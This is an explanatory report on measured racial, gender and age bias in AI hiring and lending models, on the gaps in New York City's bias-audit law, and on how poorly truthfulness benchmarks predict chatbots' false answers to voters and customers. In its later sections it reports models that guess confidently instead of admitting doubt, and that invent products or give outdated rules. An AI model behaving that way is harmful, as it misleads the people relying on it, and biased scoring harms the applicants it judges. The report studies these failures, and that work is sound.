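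A model's developer may have trained it to respond carefully when a prompt states that an applicant is Black. A neighbourhood or a dialect may not trigger that training, so associations the model learned earlier from text can still affect its answer. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the studies in the table also used different models and tasks. One 2025 study of about 361,000 résumés does not fit the pattern. According to Kitahara and Yamaguchi, leading models in that study gave lower scores to Black men and higher scores to Black women, although only the names differed.

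The measured bias also depends on the details that accompany the application. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found little bias in a simple hiring test of models such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet. When they added a real company's name and a description of its culture, or told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates, differences in interview rates rose to as much as 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female applicants. An employer's own instructions are likely to contain similar details.

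A model's stated opinions can also differ from its behaviour. In *BiasLab*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked ten models in 12 languages whether they agreed with statements such as one favouring older workers, and with the same statement reversed to favour younger workers. All ten models preferred older workers. But in Chupilkin's test, older applicants scored about 0.4 points lower than younger ones for both jobs and loans. A company that wants to know how a model will treat older applicants should test it on applications.

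### What reduces measured bias

The easiest remedy is to tell the model not to discriminate. Earlier studies found that this worked well in simple tests, but Karvonen and Marks gave their models such instructions throughout and still found gaps of up to 12 points. Gerszberg and colleagues tried asking models to make fair and unbiased decisions, and also tried asking them for reasons, but neither request consistently reduced bias. Asking for reasons also made the models up to 40% less likely to hire anyone.

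In the mortgage test, the effect depended on both the model and the wording. These are the average gaps in rejection rates between minority and White neighbourhoods, in percentage points:

| Instruction | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 4.1 | 0.6 |
| Be fair and follow lending law | Not reported here | 6.8 | Near zero |
| Ignore the neighbourhood | 5.6 | 4.6 | Near zero |
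| Act as a fair-lending examiner | 14.1 | 3.8 | 1.8 |

Telling Llama to ignore the neighbourhood cut its gap by more than half, but the same instruction slightly increased Qwen's. Instructions also made some reasons less useful. When Agarwal and colleagues told the models to be fair and follow the law, the number of comparisons in which minority neighbourhoods were given "other" as a reason significantly more often rose from 20 to 35 out of 60. The researchers did not use the message format each model learned in training, which may have weakened the instructions. A lender would need to test its own instruction before relying on it.

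Removing names helps only if nothing else reveals the same information. Karvonen and Marks removed names from résumés and added membership of an alumni group from either a historically Black college or a mostly White one. The models' decisions still showed racial bias. One of the colleges was Morehouse, which also appears on Derek Mobley's résumé in the Workday case. In Keita and colleagues' experiment, the name, title and pronouns accounted for between a third and three fifths of the pay gap in the cases where they had a clear effect. The rest came from the descriptions, so it would have remained after those details were removed.

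Further training can reduce bias, but its effect is harder to isolate. The shrinking gap across OpenAI's models is encouraging, but OpenAI changed much more than how its models treat race between 2023 and 2026, so other changes may explain the improvement. Agarwal and colleagues also tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B with extra training on financial text. Its average gap was 8.8 points, compared with 12.0 without that training, but it was much more likely to cite a lack of cash when rejecting people from some minority neighbourhoods. For Hispanic neighbourhoods in Georgia, it gave that reason in 50.0% of rejections, compared with 19.4% for the White copies. Because the extra training was for finance in general, these results don't show how well training aimed at reducing bias would work.

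The most effective remedy in these studies changes the model's internal calculations while it reads an application. Karvonen and Marks recorded the numbers that a model computes when it reads texts about Black and White people, and averaged them for each group. The difference between the two averages is a direction that tracks race, and they found one for sex in the same way. As the model read a résumé, they shifted its numbers along each direction to the midpoint between the two groups, so that this signal of race or sex was the same for every applicant.

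This usually reduced the gap in interview rates to less than one percentage point, and always to less than 2.5. It also worked when the applicant's college was the only sign of their race. Scores on a standard knowledge test fell slightly, by under 0.5% for two of the models and by between 1% and 3.7% for the Gemma 3 models. Only someone with access to a model's internal workings can make this change, so a business that uses Claude or ChatGPT over the internet would have to ask the developer to do it.

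When a business has an employee check a model's choices, the employee can easily adopt the model's bias. In an experiment that Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite, 528 people screened résumés with advice from simulated AI systems that preferred certain races. Even when the bias was moderate, people followed the advice up to 90% of the time.

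## Do bias audits detect discrimination in real use?

Passing a bias audit means that a tool, tested in one way, produced no difference between groups large enough to concern the auditor. The result may reveal little about the tool that judged a particular applicant if the audit covered too few people or the employer uses the tool differently from how it was tested. New York City has required audits of some hiring tools since July 2023, but few employers have published one, and many published audits lack basic data.

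### How the auditor's choices affect the result

In their September 2026 study, Vohra and Ravikiran found no clear bias in five current models. They also measured how their own choices as auditors affected the results. Earlier research on charitable aid had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. If this pattern held generally, an auditor could find bias in either direction by choosing whether to ask for ratings or rankings.

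The study used 12 invented applications each for jobs, loans and emergency care, and put 40 different names on each one. The models rated single applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked applications in groups of four. The reversal did not appear, but the order of the applications mattered. The application listed first gained 0.11 places on average, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest effect of race or sex was 0.049. Both effects are small and uncertain, so order may not matter more than race or sex. But an auditor who always listed White candidates first could easily mistake the effect of order for racial bias.

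Order matters much more in some other models. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four open-weight models on 210 invented résumés for 14 jobs in India. When the models compared two résumés, all four chose the stronger one more often if it came second. Two of them chose it less than half the time when it came first. An auditor can cancel this effect by showing every pair in both orders, but an employer will probably show each pair of real applicants only once. If the employer's software lists applicants alphabetically, the order could favour some ethnic groups, because surnames in different groups tend to start with different letters.

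An auditor can also miss a bias by asking a model only for a yes-or-no decision. MiniMax-M3, one of the models Roy and colleagues tested, lowered a software engineer's average score from 72.0 to 59.5 when the résumé lacked three required qualifications, but it shortlisted both versions every time. If an applicant's name lowered her score by as much, a yes-or-no audit would not detect it, but an employer that interviewed only the top five scorers might reject her.

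The models Vohra and Ravikiran tested ranked four applications equally whenever only the names differed. They did the same when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, so the ties are not evidence that the models ignore race. The models also usually recognised these requests as tests. The researchers therefore based their ranking results on applications of varying quality and rotated the names among them.

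The researchers almost mistook a difference in the strength of applications for racial bias. In a check on the wording of the question, applications with Black names scored 0.32 points lower than those with White names. The researchers' schedule had assigned Black names to weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 points in the main test, compared with 3.39 for those given White names. When the researchers compared the same applications, the gap shrank to 0.01.

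Vohra and Ravikiran recommend that auditors use several question formats, check that each group received equally strong applications, and plant a known bias to see whether the audit finds it. In their own audit, they measured a planted difference of 0.50 in the rankings as 0.48, but could not distinguish a planted difference of 0.10 from chance. New York's rules require none of these steps. They let the auditor decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out.

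### How many applications an audit needs

A small audit can easily miss real discrimination. Suppose a tool picks 12% of men and 10% of women. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor who compares real applicants needs about 3,800 men and 3,800 women. A standard formula gives the number for each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.12 × 0.88 + 0.10 × 0.90) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 3,800

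The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the 80% chance of detection. The second bracket measures how much the two selection rates vary by chance. The formula divides by the square of the gap, so detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many people.

If 12% of men and 10% of women were offered interviews, an audit with only 400 men and 400 women would detect the difference about one time in seven. The impact ratio would not be flagged either, because 10% divided by 12% is 0.83, just above the four-fifths threshold. If 50,000 women applied, 1,000 fewer of them would get an interview than at the men's rate.

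A paired test needs far fewer applications because each résumé appears once under a man's name and once under a woman's, so differences in education and experience cancel out. Suppose the tool picks both versions in 9% of pairs, only the man's in 3% and only the woman's in 1%. The selection rates are again 12% for men and 10% for women, but the auditor only has to show that the 4% of pairs with different outcomes do not split evenly between men and women. That takes about 780 pairs, or 1,560 applications instead of 7,600.

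The auditor needs more pairs if the tool changes its answer more often. In Gao and colleagues' hiring test, GPT-3.5 gave different answers in 5.8% of the pairs. At that rate, the auditor would need about 1,100 pairs to detect the same gap.

A paired test detects only the effect of the trait the auditor changes, so it would miss the disparate impact of a tool that marks down career breaks. An audit of real applicants can find that impact, but it needs a larger sample and cannot easily show the cause.

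### What a passed audit can miss

A vendor may replace the model after a yearly audit, and the new model may have different biases. The racial bias in OpenAI's small models, for example, reversed direction between 2023 and 2024. Roy and colleagues argue that changing the model, its instructions, the form of its answers or the hiring rules can alter behaviour that passed an earlier test. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, analysed 116 audits published under New York's law. They struggled to tell whether a tool had changed between one year's audit and the next because they had no version numbers.

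The auditor may test a model on its own when the employer uses a product built on it, and Karvonen and Marks found that the product's instructions can bring out bias. The employer's cut-off score also matters. Roy and colleagues looked for the score that best separated each model's "shortlist" answers from its "reject" answers. It was 53 for one model and 73 for two others, so a score of 60 could mean "shortlist" from one model and "reject" from another.

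New York's audits of scoring tools compare how many applicants in each group score above the median, not how many pass the employer's cut-off. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 510 men and 490 women score above the median. The impact ratio is 0.96, which is close to parity. But if the employer interviews only the top 100, and 65 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.54.

Large errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average, but they still harm the applicants who are scored too low. Roy and colleagues put surnames from historically disadvantaged castes and tribes on some résumés and other surnames on identical ones, and found no significant difference in scores overall. Yet GPT-OSS-120B gave one résumé 78 points under the name Pooja Duraisamy and 55 under Pooja Nadar, the surname from the disadvantaged group. For some pairs, other models favored the disadvantaged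 group's surname by as much. The researchers picked out these examples afterwards, so the examples don't show how common such errors are.

An audit that changes only names may also miss bias triggered by other signs of identity. Vohra and Ravikiran warn that their results may not hold for dialect, photographs or direct statements of race.

New York's audits also leave out résumé summaries. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) examines how a candidate's name changes a model's summary of their résumé. In one of its most extreme pairs of summaries, GPT-4o-mini listed "project management, and system implementation" for one candidate but only "user consultation" for the other. A recruiter who read only these summaries might well interview just the first candidate.

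Bias can also affect ordinary tasks that nobody thinks to audit. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) started with a US government survey of how Americans spend their time. They had GPT-5.4 play characters of different races, gender identities and political views, and choose between two reasonable actions in everyday situations. They found 506 cases, covering all 17 of the survey's categories, in which the model's choices differed significantly between groups.

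In 20 of these cases, the characters could use a formal channel, such as an online booking system, or an informal one, such as a text message. Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose the formal channel 39.9% of the time, compared with 57.4% for White, Black and Asian characters. If an AI agent made the same assumption about a real customer, it might text a plumber instead of asking for a written estimate, which would leave the customer with less evidence in a dispute.

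The 506 cases do not show how often agents are biased, because the researchers searched for differences, trying new situations when the first ones showed none. The model was also playing characters rather than serving customers. Still, the differences do not seem limited to GPT-5.4. When the researchers repeated 306 of the cases with two other companies' models, the groups' choices followed a similar order in more than 92% of those cases.

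Alexander and colleagues also asked 500 Americans which cases most deserved a review. People shown the same two cases agreed only 52.9% of the time, barely more often than chance. Some dismissed a difference because it matched a stereotype they believed. Participants generally gave low priority to cases about gender identity, including one in which every non-binary character refused a preprinted name tag. Members of the public can suggest cases experts would miss, but they will also overlook some stereotypes.

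### What happened in New York City

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after New York City began enforcing Local Law 144. They found audits from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. This does not prove the other employers broke the law, because some may not have used a hiring tool and others may have emailed their notices.

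An employer can also decide that the law does not apply to its tool, because coverage depends on how much weight the employer gives the tool's output. Two employers could therefore use the same software but have different duties, and an outsider cannot tell which of them the law covers. The researchers call this "null compliance", because the public can count only the employers that comply.

Employers have a financial reason not to publish their audit results. A single violation that continued all year would cost at most $547,500 in fines, whereas a published ratio below 0.8 could help rejected applicants win a lawsuit that costs the employer much more. Nearly all the audits the students found reported ratios above 0.8, perhaps because employers with worse results kept them private.

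By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found 116 audits from 31 organisations, including about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. The search took hundreds of hours, partly because the city keeps no central list. In 53% of these audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8. One audit can contain dozens of ratios, so this contradicts the students' findings less than it may seem to.

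The ratios are often unreliable because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool picks 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.90, but another 100 applicants did not state their sex. If all of them were women and the tool rejected them, it picked 45 of 200 women, and the true ratio is 0.45. If it picked them all, the ratio is 1.45. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.8 in this kind of worst case. The share was still 28% when they assumed that applicants with missing data belonged to each group in the same proportions as the other applicants.

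The law also lets employers use audits that contain little or none of their own data. Auditors may pool results from several employers that use the same tool, even if one interviews half its applicants and another only a few. If there is too little real data, they may use test data instead. One auditor generated the applicants' scores at random, so the results could not show how the tool treats anyone.

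The city did little to find such problems. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a review that the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published in December 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems among the same companies. Also, 75% of the staff's test calls about hiring tools to the city's information line never reached the department.

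The department had received very few complaints, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). It also did not consistently use the city's technology office when deciding whether the law covered a tool. As with lawsuits, the small number of complaints proves little, because many applicants do not know when an employer has used one of these tools.

Enforcement may improve. The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money, more staff and a new research division. The department's commissioner, Sam Levine, who led consumer protection at the FTC, has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. Separately, New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. But unless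 employers have less discretion to decide whether the law covers them, inspectors will still have to investigate how each company makes its decisions.

### Do people correct a biased recommendation?

Employers often defend a hiring tool by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. Audits of the tool alone cannot show whether that person reduces the bias or copies it.

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) measured gender bias at different stages of recruiting, using a ratio that rises as the results become fairer. The AI's recommendations scored at most 0.699. Recruiters' choices from among them scored 0.791, close to the 0.813 for recruiters who searched by hand without the recommendations. The recruiters therefore removed much, but not all, of the AI's extra bias. Choices were fairest when recruiters looked at the recommendations first and then continued searching by hand.

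People were much worse at correcting racial bias in the experiment with simulated AI advice, in which they followed a biased system up to 90% of the time. Guey and colleagues note that people without AI advice chose candidates from different racial groups at equal rates, so the bias came from the system. The recruiters in the gender study could look beyond the candidates the AI suggested, which may help explain why they did better. This explanation is uncertain because the two studies also differed in the kind of bias and the people involved.

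The design of the review probably matters as much as the reviewer's good intentions. Roy and colleagues argue that reviewers need the original evidence, a clear task and the authority to act on errors. A recruiter who sees only the tool's top 20 applicants cannot choose someone it ranked 21st. An employer could test the whole process by giving only some recruiters the AI's recommendations, then comparing whom each group chooses from the same set of paired résumés.

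### Is a weak audit better than none?

Supporters can reply that even an imperfect audit exposes serious faults and discourages companies from selling bad tools, and there is some evidence for both claims. Vohra and Ravikiran's audit reliably found the larger biases they had planted, and about half of New York's published audits showed at least one low ratio. Alexander and colleagues cite an audit of commercial face-analysis systems that publicly named the vendors, who then reduced the disparities it had found.

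But a company cannot hide a bad result when outsiders test its product and name it in public. New York employers commission their own audits, and an employer that fears a bad result may decide that the law does not cover its tool. The law could then discourage testing more than it discourages bias. Few employers would have feared being caught when the city found one problem among 32 companies.

A weak audit can also do harm by giving false reassurance. Gerchick and colleagues found a vendor that said its audit ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the published version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. An employer might buy the tool because of that claim and not test it further. If the claim is false, it could also be deceptive under consumer law.

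According to the Washington Legal Foundation, a 2026 Connecticut law will require employers, from October 2027, to tell people about a hiring tool but not to test it for bias. A court may consider any tests they have done. Not requiring audits avoids false reassurance from a poor one, but applicants then depend on employers choosing to look for bias.

New York's audits seem worth improving, because group comparisons can reveal large differences that no individual applicant would notice. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public collection of audits, permanent copies of old ones, version numbers and tests for more groups. Auditors should also state the smallest difference they could have detected. An employer could then make a claim others can check, such as "in March, this version of the tool, with our instructions and cut-off, showed no gap above two percentage points between men's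 and women's names".

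## Do truthfulness tests predict how often customers get false answers?

Laboratory tests of truthfulness are poor guides to how often customers get false answers. Most consist of short, difficult questions that the model must answer without searching the web, whereas customers ask vaguer questions and usually use products that can search. In two 2026 tests on voting questions, Anthropic's Claude gave far more faulty answers than OpenAI's models, although a Claude model leads the best-known current test of factual knowledge. All these tests measure accuracy rather than honesty, which is whether a model states what it has reason to believe.

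### From popular myths to expert facts

TruthfulQA, which Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published in 2021, has 817 questions designed to draw out popular misconceptions, such as that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. The best model they tested answered truthfully 58% of the time, compared with 94% for people. "I have no comment" counted as truthful, so a model could get a perfect score by giving that reply to every question, and the researchers measured informativeness separately. The questions have been public for years, so a high score today may only mean that the answers were in the model's training data.

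OpenAI's SimpleQA, from 2024, tests obscure facts. It has 4,326 short questions, each with a single correct answer that two people had to reach independently. It includes only questions that an earlier OpenAI model had got wrong at least once. A language model grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. GPT-4o got 38% right and 61% wrong, and declined only 1%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got fewer right (29%) but also far fewer wrong (36%), because it declined to answer 35%. GPT-4o therefore ranks higher when only right answers count, but a business that has to pay for its chatbot's mistakes might have preferred Claude.

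*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that takes this difference into account. The researchers work for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Their software drew 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and business, and removed those that were ambiguous or too easy. The researchers tell each model to answer only if it is confident, and they do not let it search. A second model then grades the answers. For a question about the heat content of coal coke, which is 24.8 million Btu per short ton, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect.

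A model's net score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, per 100 questions. A declined question counts as zero. In the first results, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth.

### What a "hallucination rate" leaves out

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of the questions a model failed to answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer instead of a partial one or none. In late October 2026 the rate was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In November it was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, the model that Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks second overall. Because the rate leaves out questions answered correctly, this does not mean that 59% of GPT-6.2 Astra's answers are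 false.

According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79 of every 100 questions correctly and has a net score (right answers minus wrong ones) of 67. It therefore gets about 12 wrong and gives a partial answer or none to the other nine. The hallucination rate excludes the 79 right answers, so it is 12 out of 21, or 57%, even though only about 12 of every 100 questions got a false answer.

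The same arithmetic works for two older models, which answered an earlier version of the test:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (2026) | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% |
| GPT-5, high effort (2025) | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025) | 16 | 22 | 62 | 26% |

A low hallucination rate can reflect caution, but it isn't evidence of knowledge. Claude 4.5 Haiku had less than half of Fable's hallucination rate but gave nearly twice as many wrong answers, because it could answer far fewer questions correctly. When it did give a definite answer, it was wrong 22 times out of 38. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, now has the third-lowest rate, at 8%.

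The rate also depends on how a company sets up the model. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort, which gives the model more computing for each answer. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy, so the test's rates from before and after that month are not directly comparable.

Developers sometimes publish much lower figures. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's launch page first listed a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra, then changed it to 2% by that evening. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the model's performance. Rates as far apart as 2% and 51% almost certainly come from different kinds of questions or different definitions.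 A buyer can't interpret either rate without knowing how the tester calculated it, which is why Texas made Pieces explain any such figure in its advertising.

### Why models learn to guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models guess largely because developers train and compare them with tests that reward guessing. Three of the four researchers work at OpenAI. Nine of the ten popular tests they checked mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Under that rule, a model that is 60% sure of an answer earns 0.6 points on average by giving it and none by admitting doubt. Even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday raises the model's expected score. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

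Some errors begin earlier, when a model learns from its training text. A model can learn spelling from patterns in the text, but birthdays follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues calculate that if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, a model at this stage will probably get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A small shop's returns policy is similar, because it may appear on only one web page and can't be inferred from other shops' policies. Post-training could teach a model to decline such questions, but this would lower its score on most popular tests.

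Kalai and colleagues want testers to state a confidence threshold, t, in the question itself. A right answer would earn 1 point and "I don't know" would earn 0, while a wrong answer would cost t/(1−t) points. If a model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t, so answering raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above the threshold. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper gives this penalty as 2, which seems to be a slip.) If a model is 60% confident, its expected score for answering is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should say that it does not know. If it is 90% confident, its expected score is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points, so it should answer.

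Artificial Analysis' net score deducts 1 point for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0.5. A guess with a 60% chance of being right therefore earns 0.2 points on average. That threshold may be good enough for trivia, but a customer about to buy a non-refundable ticket would presumably want a higher one. The proposal also depends on how well models can judge their own confidence, which the paper leaves open for current models.

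Abstaining can also withhold correct answers, as tests by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, suggest. Each year it tests ten leading chatbots on false claims in the news. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* cites its finding that they repeated such claims 35% of the time in August 2025. The figure had been 18% a year earlier. Over that year, the rate at which the chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, and accurate answers rose from 51% to 65%. In effect, the end of abstention added 14 percentage points of right answers and 17 of wrong ones. Under Kalai and colleagues' rule, that would be a net loss at any threshold of 0.5 or above.

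### Answers to voters

Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, describes the largest recent test of consumer products, which concerned the 2026 US midterm elections. Researchers working for her nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, collected 151,872 answers from seven products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Google's AI summaries. They took the wording of their questions from popular Google searches. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote contained a wrong or outdated fact, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. About a third of Claude's answers on voting contained a wrong or outdated fact, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

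NPR published the companies' responses in November. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, which lets programmers send requests directly to a model. The nonprofit replied that it had also gotten similar results from Claude's website. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's election answers.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, ran a smaller test with more detailed grading. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), it collected 2,400 answers from six models in June, with web search switched on. The researchers first wrote full reference answers from official sources. A language model flagged possible mistakes in the answers about voting rules, and seven analysts then graded them by hand. In English, 12% of these answers were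 wrong or outdated, and another 16% left out something a voter might need. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. In Spanish, 18% were wrong or outdated.

These rates are probably higher than the national average, because the researchers chose ten states where rules had recently changed or were in dispute. They also asked each question only once, so small differences between models could be due to chance. But the gap between the best and worst models was wide. GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers to 89% of the English questions about voting rules, compared with 64% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 61% for Muse Spark.

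The result also depends on what a tester counts as a failure. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports on a study by the company Forum AI, in which four chatbots "failed on accuracy, bias, or source selection 90% of the time" when asked about elections. Only about 36% of the answers contained a factual error. An accurate report of chatbots' failure rate on election questions in the same year could therefore give 6%, 14%, 36% or 90%.

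These rates don't measure whether people would have done better without a chatbot. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that chatbots debunked false stories about three quarters of the time. One expert told NPR that a teacher would be "ecstatic" if students did as well with an ordinary search engine.

### News, money and law

The European broadcasters' study that Florida cites in its suit against OpenAI had unusually well-qualified graders. In 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries checked about 3,000 answers in 14 languages against their own knowledge of the news. They found serious sourcing problems in 31% of answers and major accuracy problems in a smaller share. Google's Gemini had significant problems of some kind in 76% of its answers. The journalists had asked the assistants to use reporting from the journalists' own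 broadcasters where possible. Few ordinary users would do this, and it may have led to more sourcing problems.

In the 2025 test that included the false ISA allowance, Which? had its own experts grade six tools' answers to 40 questions about money, law, health, travel and consumer rights. TechRound lists the overall scores, which ranged from 71% for Perplexity to 55% for Meta AI. ChatGPT, the most widely used of the six, came second from last with 64%.

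In a later test, Which? put 15 questions about personal finance to the free versions of five tools. ChatGPT invented a savings product and recommended a pensions service that no longer exists. Copilot and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, gave capital gains tax rates that had been out of date since October 2024. Experts gave each answer up to 20 points for accuracy, and the tools scored between 58% and 67%. An answer that was mostly right could still lose several points, so these scores don't show what share of the answers were false.

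Google objected that 15 questions are too few to be representative. That seems a fair criticism of the ranking, since Perplexity came first in one Which? test and joint last in the next. The objection is weaker for individual errors, because one invented savings account can mislead anyone who asks the same question. OpenAI said that ChatGPT gave different results when the company repeated the test with web search on. Microsoft replied that its products are not meant to replace professional advice.

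Specialist legal products make mistakes too. In 2024 Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on about 200 legal questions. These tools search a library of real cases before answering. They gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of the questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without such a library. Searching helped, but LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" legal citations. The companies have had two years to improve these products, so the result is better evidence about that advertising than about the tools lawyers use now.

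### Do the rankings match?

No published study seems to have taken the same versions of several models, scored them on a factual benchmark and then counted their errors in real customers' conversations. The nearest substitute is to compare rankings from separate tests, and these do not match well:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, autumn 2026 | 59% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 50% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
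| Accurate and complete answers on voting rules, June 2026 | 89% (GPT-5.5) | 64% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
| Wrong or outdated answers on voting, October 2026 | About 10% (ChatGPT) | About 33% (Claude) |

A company choosing a chatbot by either hallucination rate or accuracy would have picked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although OpenAI's products made far fewer mistakes about voting. The comparison is rough, because Fable is an expensive model and voters mostly use free ones. It also doesn't show that OpenAI's products are better for refund questions, which nobody tested here. But it is a good reason to doubt that a benchmark score predicts how well a product will perform.

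Careless measurement does not explain the mismatch. Jackson and colleagues ran their test ten times on a sample of models and got almost identical scores each time. When Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' scores on published and secret questions, the correlation was 0.991, so the models had apparently not just memorised the published questions. The test consistently measures what a model can recall, but customers usually rely on a product that does much more than recall facts.

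### What the benchmarks leave out

Web search is probably the biggest difference. It can supply a fact that the model never learned, but it can also bring other people's mistakes into the answer. In *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) analysed more than 3,000 guides that six chatbots wrote for addresses across the United States. One guide included a Missouri Senate race that did not exist. Errors in the guides often came from inaccurate websites that seemed to have been written with AI.

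Searching more often does not guarantee better answers. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched the web for 95% of a set of questions about the midterms, and took this as evidence that users get up-to-date information. In de la Fuente and colleagues' test, the same model, with search available, gave accurate and complete answers only 64% of the time. A model also has to find the right page, check its date and apply the information to the question. If a search turns up nothing useful, ordinary scoring in training still rewards guessing.

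Benchmark writers remove vague questions that customers still ask. "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has several possible answers, so Jackson and colleagues' software changed it to ask for a Privy Council case from 2020. A customer is much more likely to ask the first version. The consumer group Which? asked ChatGPT and Gemini about travel insurance for people with medical conditions without mentioning Britain, and both replied that insurers look back 60 to 180 days, which is the American practice. British insurers generally ask about the past two to five years, so a traveller who followed the answer could have failed to declare an illness and lost her cover.

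Nearly all these tests also stop after one question, whereas customers add details and ask follow-up questions. In 2025, Philippe Laban and colleagues gave 15 models tasks such as writing code and solving maths problems. Performance was on average 39% lower when simulated users revealed what they wanted over several messages than when they put everything in one message. Those tasks were not factual questions and the models are now old, but the result suggests that single-question tests may make a chatbot look more reliable than it is.

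Some tests also examine only the underlying model, not the app that customers use. Apps have system prompts, filters and election safeguards that the developer interface may lack. De la Fuente and colleagues used that interface for five of their six models and warn that voters may see different answers. The app's answers could be better or worse than the test results, because an app may also remember earlier chats and tailor its answers to them. The fairest test would use the app itself, as Which? did, but testing by hand is slow, which is one reason the Which? samples are so small.

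Even in the app, a correct answer does not guarantee that the next one will be correct. States United's *AI and Elections* found that ChatGPT and Google's AI gave voters inconsistent answers, although such products were becoming more accurate. A company that tests each question only once could easily miss a mistake that one in ten customers would see.

### Can links and automatic checks catch the errors?

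OpenAI told Which? that ChatGPT's links let users check its information. A link helps only if it leads to the right page and that page is correct and supports the answer. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) describes two tests by Columbia University's Tow Center of whether AI search tools identify the right source. In one, researchers asked ChatGPT's search tool 200 times to identify the source of a quotation, and it was confidently wrong 146 times. A follow-up in 2025 found that AI search tools cited the wrong news source 60% of the time. These tools have changed a good deal since then.

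More recent tests suggest that links are a poor sign of accuracy. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were the two most accurate models in de la Fuente and colleagues' test, although they cited very different numbers and kinds of sources. Muse Spark's answers were wrong about as often when they cited social media as when they did not. Some links were also unhelpful. When a Which? researcher asked about council tax, ChatGPT linked to a Reddit discussion, and Copilot answered a question about selling a home quickly with a paid link to a company offering cash.

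The Pew finding about clicks on AI summaries suggests that few people check the answers anyway. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) point out that Google's AI Overviews reach more than 2 billion users, who may not realise they are reading text written by AI.

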